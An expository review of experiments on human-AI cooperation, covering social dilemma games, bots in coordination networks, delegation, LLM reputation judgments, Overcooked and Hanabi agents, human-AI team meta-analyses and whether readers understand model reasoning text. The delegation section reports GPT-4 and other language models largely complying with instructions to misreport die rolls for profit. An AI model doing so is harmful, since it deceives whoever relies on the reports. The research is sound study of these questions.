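Machines can affect how people treat each other, even when those people never deal with one directly. Someone who suspects that her colleagues let chatbots write their share of a report may put less work into her own. Researchers study such effects with group games. The standard one is the *public goods game*, a social dilemma that usually has more than two players.

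Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, gave each of four players 20 tokens to divide between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account pays its owner 1 coin. A token in the group account pays each of the four players 0.4 coins, so contributing it costs the player 0.6 coins and gives the other three 1.2 in total. If all four contribute everything, each earns 80 × 0.4 = 32 coins. If nobody contributes, each earns 20. But if one player keeps all her tokens while the others contribute everything, she earns 20 + 60 × 0.4 = 44 and they earn 24 each.

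The same people also played the *weakest-link game*, a coordination game in which everyone's return depends on the smallest contribution in the group. A large contribution therefore pays off only if all the others match it.

### When others may be asking an AI

In April 2026, 241 people from the University of Bonn's volunteer pool played each game once, online. The researchers told 81 of them that nobody in their group could use AI. They told a second set of 80 that they couldn't use it themselves but that some of the others might. The remaining 80 were allowed to use it, so what the second set had been told was true. The table compares the two sets of people who couldn't use AI.

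| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game (out of 20 tokens)** | | |
| Own contribution | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| What they thought others consider appropriate | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| What they expected others to contribute | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| **Weakest-link game (out of 20 hours of effort)** | | |
| Own effort | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| What they thought others consider appropriate | 10.1 | 9.0 |
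| What they expected others to contribute | 11.4 | 9.4 |

Knowing that others might consult an AI lowered contributions by 22% and effort in the weakest-link game by 18%. (The paper gives 29% and 21% because it measures each gap from the lower figure.) Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the fall in contributions but had expected effort to rise. They reasoned that an AI adviser should help people see that everyone does best at full effort.

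Even slight doubts about the other players can reduce effort in this game. Each hour of the lowest contribution earns every member 1.6 coins, and each hour kept back earns its owner 1. Suppose a player thinks that each of the other three will contribute either all 20 hours or none. If she contributes everything, she earns 32 coins when all three do the same and nothing otherwise. If she keeps her hours, she earns 20 for certain. Contributing therefore earns more on average only if the chance that all three contribute is above 62.5%, which requires each of them to be about 85% likely to do it. If the thought of AI lowers that likelihood from 90% to 80%, the chance that all three contribute falls from 73% to 51%, and she earns more on average by keeping her hours.

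Participants had good reason to be unsure what an AI would advise. When the researchers described the weakest-link game to two chatbots 100 times each, Gemini 3 Fast recommended full effort 95 times, while ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended no effort 81 times. In the public goods game, ChatGPT recommended contributing nothing 95 times, and Gemini did so 43 times.

The two games also differed in which beliefs changed. In the weakest-link game, participants expected less effort from others and themselves considered less effort appropriate. With beliefs held constant, the gap in effort almost disappears. In the public goods game, expectations of others' contributions hardly changed, but participants thought others considered smaller contributions appropriate. The gap in contributions remains even with beliefs held constant, so something else probably affected contributions, perhaps social distance.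 On an 11-point scale of closeness to their group, participants averaged 6.2 when nobody could use AI and 5 when others might. These comparisons are only suggestive, since the researchers asked about beliefs and closeness after people had made their choices.

People's basic approach to cooperation stayed much the same. Participants also said how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. *Conditional cooperators*, who gave more when others gave more, made up 73% of participants when nobody could use AI and 80% when others might, a difference that wasn't significant. Free-riders, who never gave anything, made up 12% and 13% respectively. Conditional cooperators responded a little less strongly when others might use AI, adding about 0.8 tokens for each extra token from the others instead of 0.94. Because most participants would still give more if others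 did, evidence that the others were contributing might have restored much of the lost cooperation.

The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Both effects were about 0.3 standard deviations, but the sample size was chosen to detect effects of 0.4. The fall in contributions had a p-value of 0.042 on a one-sided test. The result also conflicts with the larger British experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, in which an index of payoffs was 0.71 under hidden delegation to ChatGPT and 0.69 when people knew they faced a human. The Bonn instructions mentioned AI immediately before each decision and told people that others might have a tool they couldn't use, which may have made them more suspicious. But people who were allowed to use AI contributed no more (7.1 tokens), so resentment at being left out is probably not the whole explanation.

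When people play a game only once, they can judge an AI player only by its label. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) studies groups in which one member is described as an AI, and concludes that behaviour drives cooperation in mixed groups, whatever the member's identity. That fits the stability of conditional cooperation in Bonn. If people mostly match what others do, the label should matter less after a few rounds.

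### Why slightly random bots helped

Machines can also make a group work better. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for a colouring game. Each network had 20 positions, and each player chose green, orange or purple and could change colour at any time. The group succeeded when no two linked players had the same colour, and the faster that happened, the more everyone earned. Players saw only their direct neighbours' colours. In most networks, three simple programs, or bots, replaced three people.

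Groups of people often got stuck. Suppose two linked players are both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Either player would still clash with someone if she changed colour, so neither gains by switching and both stay green. If one turns orange anyway, the clash moves to her link with the orange neighbour, who may be free to turn purple and remove it. Getting unstuck therefore requires someone to make a move that looks pointless or even harmful from what she can see.

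The bots normally chose whichever colour reduced their own clashes, but some of them picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis placed them in the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones, or random ones. When the bots held the best-connected positions and chose at random 10% of the time, 17 of 20 groups solved the problem within five minutes, compared with 20 of 30 all-human groups. The median time was 103 seconds, compared with 232 for the all-human groups.

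The bots helped when they had 10% randomness, but not when they had none or 30%. Bots that never acted randomly reduced the number of clashes but made the stuck ones last longer, and people around them became less willing to experiment. Bots with 30% randomness broke up stuck clashes but created so many new ones that they unsettled the whole network. Bots with 10% randomness made the central human players more adventurous and the players at the edges steadier, so that even clashes between people with no link to a bot ended sooner. These groups did about as well as groups in which the researchers had fixed three players' colours in advance to match a known solution, although the bots had access only to their own neighbours' colours.

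Only this one of the nine combinations of bot randomness and position made groups significantly faster than people alone (p = 0.015), so the result may not carry over to other tasks. The bots helped most in networks with few possible solutions. The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours.

In a further experiment, 340 people were aware that bots were playing, and their groups solved the problem about as fast as groups that hadn't been told. This contrasts with the machine penalty in games between one person and one machine, but in the colouring game everyone wants the same result and nobody can gain by exploiting a bot. Disclosure may do little harm in such cases. Shared goals don't guarantee that machines will help, though. Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski in which automated co-workers lowered team performance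 and trust even when the machine was better at the job than the people.

Bots have also raised cooperation where interests conflict, by changing who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a public goods game in 64 networks. Cooperation in such games usually declines over time, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners. This worked better than the other strategies tested. A company that runs a social network could make similar changes to whose posts people see, with good or bad effects.

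### How trust spreads through a mixed group

In a group, people also watch how others behave and decide whom to trust. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 7,917 people, of how this changes when some members are bots. In the game, a Helper has money and can share it equally with a Beneficiary, who has none. A Punisher sees what the Helper does and can give up a quarter of her own money to make a selfish Helper lose half of his. A Trustor then sees how the Helper or the Punisher behaved and decides how much money to send that player in a Trust Game.

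When the Beneficiary was a person, 86% of Helpers shared. When it was a bot, 59% did. The consequences of refusing changed as well.

| | Beneficiary is a person | Beneficiary is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Trust in a Helper who shared | 68% | 63% |
| Trust in a Helper who refused | 14% | 27% |
| Punishers who punished a refusal | 48% | 27% |
| Trust gained by punishing a refusal | 21 points | 5 points |

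People who shared with a bot earned about as much trust as people who shared with a person, but others were more lenient towards those who refused to share with a bot than towards those who refused to share with a person. People also had less reason to punish someone for refusing to share with a bot, because doing so earned them almost no trust. Makovi and colleagues suggest that these effects reinforce each other: people share less with bots partly because they lose less trust by refusing, and they lose less trust partly because others gain little by enforcing the norm.

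Bots that acted generously or punished selfishness did better than bots that needed help. People trusted a bot that shared with a person 45 points more than one that refused, compared with a 54-point difference for human Helpers. A bot that punished a selfish person gained about as much trust as a human Punisher did. People therefore seem fairly willing to let machines enforce norms among humans, but less sure that those norms cover the treatment of machines.

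That uncertainty makes the leniency easier to defend. A bot has no use for money, so withholding money from one may reveal little about how a person would treat somebody who needs it. In the human-only game, 47% of participants cited morality or some other principle as a reason for their decision, compared with 21% when the Beneficiaries were bots.

Trust was also linked to what people thought others believed. In a later study, participants estimated how many others thought that a Helper should share or that a Punisher should punish. Those who perceived more agreement said they would give more extra trust to somebody who followed the norm. The decisions were imagined, with no money at stake, and the correlation doesn't establish that perceived agreement caused the extra trust. In two further studies, researchers therefore told participants how much agreement there was about helping. Under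 some conditions, this narrowed the gap between how people treated bots, or those who dealt with bots, and how they treated everyone else. The finding resembles the Bonn result, where the possibility of AI lowered people's idea of what others consider appropriate. Publishing what most members of a community think may be an inexpensive way to support cooperation if most of them favour it.

### Handing the decision to an agent

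People can also join a group through a machine that acts for them. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, using a game that resembles the problem of preventing climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reach 120, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If they fall short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses what they have left. A fair share is 2 units a round, which leaves each player with 20.

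Twelve groups of people played for themselves, and 8 of them (67%) reached the target. In another 15 groups, each participant chose one of five simple agents to play for them and could not change it during the game; 13 of these groups (87%) reached the target. In a third version, participants set their own agent's rules, and 7 of 8 groups (88%) succeeded. The differences are encouraging, but the samples are very small. A standard exact test comparing 13 of 15 with 8 of 12 gives a p-value of about 0.36, so chance could easily explain the difference between the first two versions.

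Even so, Domingos and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for it. Somebody who must commit in advance has to think about how the whole game will end, and can't stop contributing in round six because another player annoyed her. She may also worry less about betrayal when an agent deals with the others for her. Most participants said afterwards that the group's success had motivated them. Most would rather play the game themselves next time, but those who had set their own agent's rules were more willing to delegate again.

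Delegating to people seems to work differently from delegating to artificial agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants who could choose a human agent to divide money for them tended to choose one who gave little away. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, by Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), examines what is lost when people program their intentions into an artificial agent.

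The benefit of delegation also disappeared when people played alongside the agents. Domingos and colleagues formed 16 groups, each with three people and three agents taken from groups that had succeeded before. Eleven groups (69%) reached the target, about the same share as groups of people alone. In the groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought the people had contributed more than the agents, but the agents had contributed very slightly more.

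In a different task, delegation made people much less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had participants roll a die in private ten times and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. When participants made the reports themselves, about 95% were honest. When others had a machine report for them, their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions.

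| How participants instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote down which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The pattern was nearly identical in a study of 597 people who had to delegate and another of 801 who could choose, so it doesn't arise just because cheats prefer to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. A participant who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has explicitly asked for a false report, whereas one who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine misreport the roll and avoid thinking about it. The 15% figure probably overstates the effect somewhat, because anyone who set the dial even one notch below full accuracy counted as dishonest.

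This could also explain why delegation appeared to help in the collective-risk game. Participants in that game either chose an agent with a definite plan for what to contribute or wrote the plan themselves. To free-ride, they had to pick an agent that gave nothing or set their agent's contributions to zero. They could not turn a dial toward "more profit" and leave the selfish choice to the machine.

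The payoffs probably mattered as well. Cheating in the die task always paid, and nobody could catch the cheat. In the collective-risk game, if one agent gives nothing while the other five give 2 units a round, the group reaches only 100 units, short of the target, and that agent's owner can expect to keep only 4 of her 40 units. Explicit instructions also didn't eliminate dishonesty in the die task. Honesty still fell from 95% to 75%, which the researchers hadn't anticipated. A direct test would have people in the collective-risk game instruct their agents with a dial that runs from reaching the target to keeping their money. If the form of instruction matters as much as it seems to, contributions should fall.

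People now mostly instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which can be as exact as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating by their own account, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people. The agents differed in how they responded. About half of the human agents refused an instruction to cheat fully, although they earned money for complying, while GPT-4 and three other language models of that period overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task worked best at stopping the models, but nobody can write one for every task in advance. Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Even so, the possibility that a human agent will refuse is a safeguard, and people lose it if they delegate to a machine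 that follows every instruction.

### Language models as judges of reputation

A group can also use machines to decide who has behaved well. People often help those with a good reputation and refuse to help those with a bad one, which makes helping strangers worthwhile. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models 43,200 short cases in which one person helps another or refuses, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or a bad reputation.

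Nearly all the models agreed that helping a person with a good reputation is good and refusing is bad, but they disagreed about helping or refusing people with bad reputations. Pires and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players to see how much cooperation each of the four simplest rules for judging reputation would support if everyone accepted the same verdicts.

| Rule | Helping a person with a bad reputation | Refusing to help such a person | Cooperation in the simulation |
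|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image score | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Under stern judging and simple standing, a player can refuse to cooperate with a known cheat without harming her own reputation. Under image score, refusing gives her a bad reputation, so others refuse to cooperate with her, and bad reputations spread. Most models fell between image score and simple standing, with newer versions generally closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

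The ranking changed when each player kept a private opinion of the others. Llama's rule then produced almost no cooperation. If a player refuses to cooperate with someone she considers a cheat, an onlooker who thinks well of him will judge her as bad, and such disagreements multiply. The rule used by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is close to image score, produced only moderate cooperation but held up much better. When Pires and colleagues told several models to judge players in a way that would maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image score, which does worse than simple standing when reputations are public.

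The models' verdicts are real data, but no person took part in the simulation. Its players follow one of three fixed strategies, tend to copy whoever earns more, and accept each verdict without question. Real people might ignore a chatbot's opinion, argue with it, or trust it less because it comes from a machine. Simulations in which language models play all the roles have a similar weakness. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2025), Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues had small models play a public goods game. Cooperation rose from 65% under neutral instructions to 93% when the instructions mentioned society's wealth. Oddly, it also rose to 89% when the researchers told each model to maximise its own wealth, so these models are a poor guide to how people would respond to the same words.

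An experiment with people can also contradict the researchers' assumptions. Atella-Suri and Kube assumed that people would expect AI advice to improve coordination, but their participants put in less effort. A simulation built on that assumption would have shown effort increasing, because a simulation mostly works out the consequences of its assumptions.

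## Experiments on shared tasks

In many jobs, unlike in a social dilemma, nobody gains by failing to cooperate. A person and a kitchen robot making dinner have the same goal, so if they fail, the likely reason is that one of them lacks skill or that they coordinate badly. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, shared tasks therefore test ability, especially the ability to work with an unfamiliar partner.

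### Why practice with copies fails

Programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft learned largely through *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explained why self-play works less well when both players are on the same side. In a game of pure conflict, a program can plan for a perfect opponent, and any human mistake helps it. In their example, the program chooses a move worth 3 points against perfect play and gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In a shared task, it chooses the move that leads to 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but the person responds differently and both get 1, the worst result available.

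Besides human error, cooperation can fail because a shared task often has several equally good solutions. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a red and a blue player start on opposite sides of a grid and score by standing on two different green squares. One pair trained through self-play may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another learns the reverse, and both pairs play perfectly. But if the first pair's red player meets the second pair's blue player, both go up and neither scores. More practice within each pair doesn't fix this, because once a pair has settled on a convention, neither player gains by trying the other one.

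In the card game Hanabi, programs that trained together developed private conventions that no person would immediately understand. For example, they used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. When researchers mixed learning programs from separate training runs, the teams scored barely above zero, according to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019).

To study the problem with human players, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both earn the same reward for each delivery. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In another kitchen, where the cooks walk around a ring, self-play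 agents usually relied on traffic going one way. They kept bumping into people coming the other way until the people gave way.

### Training with a model of people

As a remedy, Carroll and colleagues tried giving the agent a more humanlike partner to practise with. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a neural network to imitate the players' moves. A new agent then started with self-play and gradually switched to playing with this network.

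They tested it with 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent that had practised with the imitation scored significantly higher than a self-play agent and an agent from a group that had trained together. It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner did better than two people playing together.

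The advantage was smaller than it had been with simulated partners. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned the self-play agents' habits during the game and worked around them, which a simulated partner with fixed behaviour can't do. Simulations can therefore exaggerate how badly an agent will do with people.

It is also unclear why the human recordings helped. The imitation behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so the new agent may have benefited simply from encountering more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but later work made it more plausible.

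### Training with varied partners

If varied training partners are enough, a developer may not need recordings of people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents could arrive at different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent at the start, middle and end of its training, which gave them 96 partners of varying skill. They then trained a new agent to score well with all of them. Because the partners no longer changed, the new agent had to adapt to them.

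In the test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the new agent delivered more soup than teams with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained with a model that imitated people. Participants also preferred the new agent.

The unskilled partners were essential. When the researchers trained a version with only the finished partners, deliveries with a program that imitated a person fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and performance with real people also fell significantly. One likely reason is that people spend much of the game standing still. Skilled self-play agents rarely do, so an agent that has practised only with them never learns what to do when someone is in the way. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me."

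An agent trained with partners that play in varied ways can still fail with a person who has different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions fetches only tomatoes, but an agent trained by fictitious co-play adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. All its practice partners had been trained to maximise the score, and none had a separate preference such as avoiding onions.

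Random starting points may also fail to produce enough different conventions. CoMeDi instead trains partners to differ from each other. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested it and three other agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi scored higher than the average for people paired with a human expert (p = 0.045). With one kitchen and so few people, this is weak evidence of superhuman teamwork. The more useful finding is that people followed several conventions, so an agent can't just learn a single human way to play.

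### Training in many kitchens

These agents all trained in the kitchens where people later tested them. Jha and colleagues took agents that had trained in a single kitchen to work with unfamiliar partners and put them in 100 new kitchens, where the agents scored no points. An agent can learn to walk to the third square from the left and press a button without learning anything about cooking that applies in another kitchen.

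Carroll and colleagues guessed in 2019 that self-play might work better if an agent had to cope with arbitrary kitchens, because it would need more general conventions. Jha and colleagues tested this with a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. Their agent practised only with itself, but the kitchen kept changing.

They then had 80 people play in two of the hardest standard kitchens, neither of which the agent had encountered in training. The agent scored higher than a fictitious co-play agent that had trained in those kitchens, but lower than E3T, which had also trained there. E3T had trained with a partner whose moves were partly random and had learned to predict what its partner would do.

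People nevertheless gave the many-kitchen agent better ratings than E3T, although the paper reports a significant difference only for a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen. The many-kitchen agent also had the fewest collisions. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of a person's way can lower the score when that person has a poor plan.

Agents trained in varied surroundings can still have private conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the many-kitchen method on a simpler task, in which both players must reach the same one of two goals. Agents trained with that method coped with new goal locations, but when their partner was also unfamiliar, they scored only about half as much as agents trained with both varied surroundings and varied partners. In Overcooked, separately trained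 agents also had different habits, with some going clockwise round the ring from a certain corner and others going the opposite way.

Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two remedies. They trained six partners across many kitchens, saved each at three stages, and had a new agent practise with all these partners, also across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. To do this well, it had to anticipate its partner's next move.

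The agent's choices varied with the skill of its simulated partner. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled and could be expected to add the last one. With a weak partner, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The agent relied on its partner about as much as the partner's ability justified, which is the aim of calibrated trust in people.

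In a test with 73 people, the new agent scored higher than five other agents. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in the two test kitchens, though four of the other agents had. But Zhang and colleagues didn't include E3T, the top scorer with people in the 2025 experiment, so nobody yet knows which of the two is the better partner.

### Score and trust in Hanabi

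In Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. They have to play cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. They can give each other a limited number of hints, which help only if the partner interprets them correctly.

The method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) makes it harder for bots to form private codes. It shuffles the game's interchangeable labels, such as colours, during training, so that two copies of a bot can't agree on a secret meaning for "red". The resulting bot averaged 15.75 points with people, significantly more than a self-play bot did, although the self-play bot averaged about 24 with a copy of itself. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports averages of 15 for the best rule-based bots with people and 17 for pairs of people online.

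In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi with a learned agent and a rule-based one, without telling them which was which. The scores didn't differ significantly, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found it unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well. Both partners were machines, so the machine penalty can't explain why people viewed them differently.

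A team's score may not reflect how much a player trusts her AI partner, because it measures only what the team achieved. On Jacovi and Miller's account, the purpose of trust is to anticipate what the other party will do, and a player can finish with a decent score without being able to do that. Suppose a learned agent's moves usually work out, but she has to puzzle over every turn because she can't tell why it gave a hint or whether it understood hers. A rule-based bot that follows common human conventions may do no better, but she knows what its hints mean.

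In Overcooked, too, people's preferences have not always matched the scores. In the experiment by Strouse and colleagues, participants clearly preferred the agent that had practised with an imitation of people to one from a group that had trained together, though both delivered about the same amount of soup. The many-kitchen agent of Jha and colleagues was popular despite scoring lower than E3T. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) examined this difference on a larger scale, with 241 people playing Hanabi. The team's final score was a worse predictor of people's preferences than other measures, such as how varied an agent's actions were and how well it played with other AIs.

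A developer who trains an agent only for score may therefore build one that people abandon when they have a choice, which participants in these experiments did not have. But ratings are a poor substitute for score, because people may like a partner that isn't trustworthy. An agent could earn high ratings by always giving way to its partner, even when the partner is about to ruin the soup.

### Whether the pair beats its better member

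Some kitchens in the video game Overcooked require two cooks, but a person or an AI system could do most office work or medical diagnosis alone. In such work, a partnership that performs worse than one of its members would alone needs a justification other than performance.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

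The three researchers' follow-up analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, such as language models. Hardly any studies appear in both analyses.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | mostly not generative | generative |
| Evidence | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
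| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Part of that shortfall may be a statistical artefact, since researchers who pick the better performer after seeing the results are more likely to pick one that was lucky. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, because the 2024 results varied systematically.

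When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two experiments with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate show the contrast. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. At classifying bird pictures, people were 81% accurate on their own and 90% accurate with the AI.

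A rough calculation shows how much better people were at using the AI's advice about birds. Suppose that people's errors are independent of the AI's, and that people keep any answer on which the two agree. Exactly one of them is then right about

$$0.73\times 0.45 + 0.27\times 0.55 \approx 48\%$$

of the reviews, and by the same sum about 36% of the bird pictures. To reach the observed accuracy, people must have chosen the right side in about 60% of these cases for reviews and 86% for birds. Always following the AI would have been right in 69% of the cases for reviews. This fits the explanation that Vaccaro and colleagues offer: people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI.

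The type of task made a difference too. The combination fell short by 0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain of 0.22 was far from significant.

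The 2024 paper recommended more work on generative AI for creative tasks as a promising way for people and AI to do better together than either does alone. The 2026 average shows that using generative AI hasn't been enough by itself. Results were better in studies where people and AI divided the work, whether the comparison was with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. But these studies may have differed in other ways, and the researchers compared many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. An experiment that randomly assigns human–AI pairs to divide the work or share all of it would be more convincing.

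The 2026 analysis has some unusual weaknesses. AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. A model from a different company rechecked 30 papers at each stage and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions on whether to include a paper. The researchers themselves checked only small samples. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the less favourable figure is based on much less evidence.

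The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish. Many of them must have used models that have since been replaced, so the average is weak evidence about the newest agents, which can do long tasks with little help. If the 2024 pattern holds, a person who makes the final decision will lower performance more as the AI improves. The confidence intervals for the two average losses overlap, so there is no clear sign of this yet. But Vaccaro and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and in such cases the useful comparison is with people alone.

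### First meetings and long partnerships

Most of the game experiments measure how well people work with a machine they have just met. Zhang and colleagues had each participant play one short game with each agent. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) had 94 people play Hanabi with a person and two kinds of bot, but for only two games each, which it describes as limited compared with a natural long-term partnership.

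Short games are a good test for machines that people will meet only once, such as a self-driving car at a junction. They also let researchers compare agents under equal conditions, before participants have learned to compensate for an agent's faults. But the agent that does best in a short game may not be the best partner over a year. Suppose an adaptable agent and its user deliver 10 soups in every game. A more rigid agent and its user deliver 6 in the first game, then one more each time as the user learns the agent's habits, up to 12. The rigid agent's total is higher from the eleventh game on, but in a study of two games the adaptable agent would lead by 20 soups to 13.

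According to *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), many serious Hanabi players play mostly with people they know, so that they can discuss and improve their strategies after a game. In its experiments, experts with more than 500 hours of play did clearly better with each other than with AI agents, although the samples were small. Language models can discuss a game afterwards, unlike the specialised programs used as agents in the Overcooked and Hanabi experiments. A pair that talks over its mistakes might replace a private convention with a shared one, but none of these experiments tested that.

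Long partnerships can also do harm that a short test can't detect. Vaccaro and colleagues warn in their 2026 analysis that their averages don't show how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills. They cite a study by Bastani and colleagues that found generative AI without guardrails can harm high-school students' learning in mathematics. A person whose skills decline may still score well with the AI while getting worse at noticing its errors.

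Short games provide even less evidence about trust than about performance. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $11 each for their time, and mistakes in the cooking game harmed nobody. Without the risk that Jacovi and Miller consider necessary for trust, the ratings mostly measure whether people liked a partner and could follow what it was doing. A one-minute game is also too short for an AI to earn trust through its record. A better experiment would keep the same pairs together for weeks on work that matters to them, update the AI partway through, and let people choose each day whether to use it. Researchers could then see whether people check its work less as its record grows, and whether they start checking again after the update.

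## How well people understand an AI by watching it

Bertino and colleagues claimed in a white paper that people can't fully understand AI systems as passive observers, which implies that they would understand more by taking part. The paper gave no evidence for either idea.

Researchers have studied whether people who watch an AI system can tell why it gave an answer, whether the answer is sound, and when the system is failing. These abilities are narrower than full comprehension. Watching can mean reading the text a system writes before it answers, reviewing its finished work, or supervising it for hours.

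### What readers make of reasoning text

Many language models now write step-by-step text before they answer. This text reads like a person thinking aloud, so it seems to show why the model answered as it did. Intrinsic trust, in Jacovi and Miller's sense, depends on that kind of insight. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones.

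They first had to find the right answers themselves, which they did by experiment. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved 15 grade-school maths problems, and the researchers split each reasoning text into sentences. They then chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model write the target again. The models ran without any randomness, so a change could come only from the deletion. If $M$ is the model, $q$ the problem and $s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}$ the sentences before the target, then sentence $s_c$ influences the target when

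$$M(q,\; s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}) \;\not\approx\; M(q,\; s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}\text{ without } s_c),$$

where $\not\approx$ means that the two resulting sentences differ in meaning. Another language model rated how similar they were. Levy and colleagues kept only the clear cases and confirmed a sample of 200 by hand.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a problem, the text up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. Participants tried to pick that one. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote in place of the target when the influential sentence was missing. The half who scored best earned a bonus.

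Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best scored 48% and the worst 12%. Scientific training, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. These majority votes were right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract and 40% according to its results section. The 40% figure must be the correct one, because 42% of 25 questions is not a whole number.

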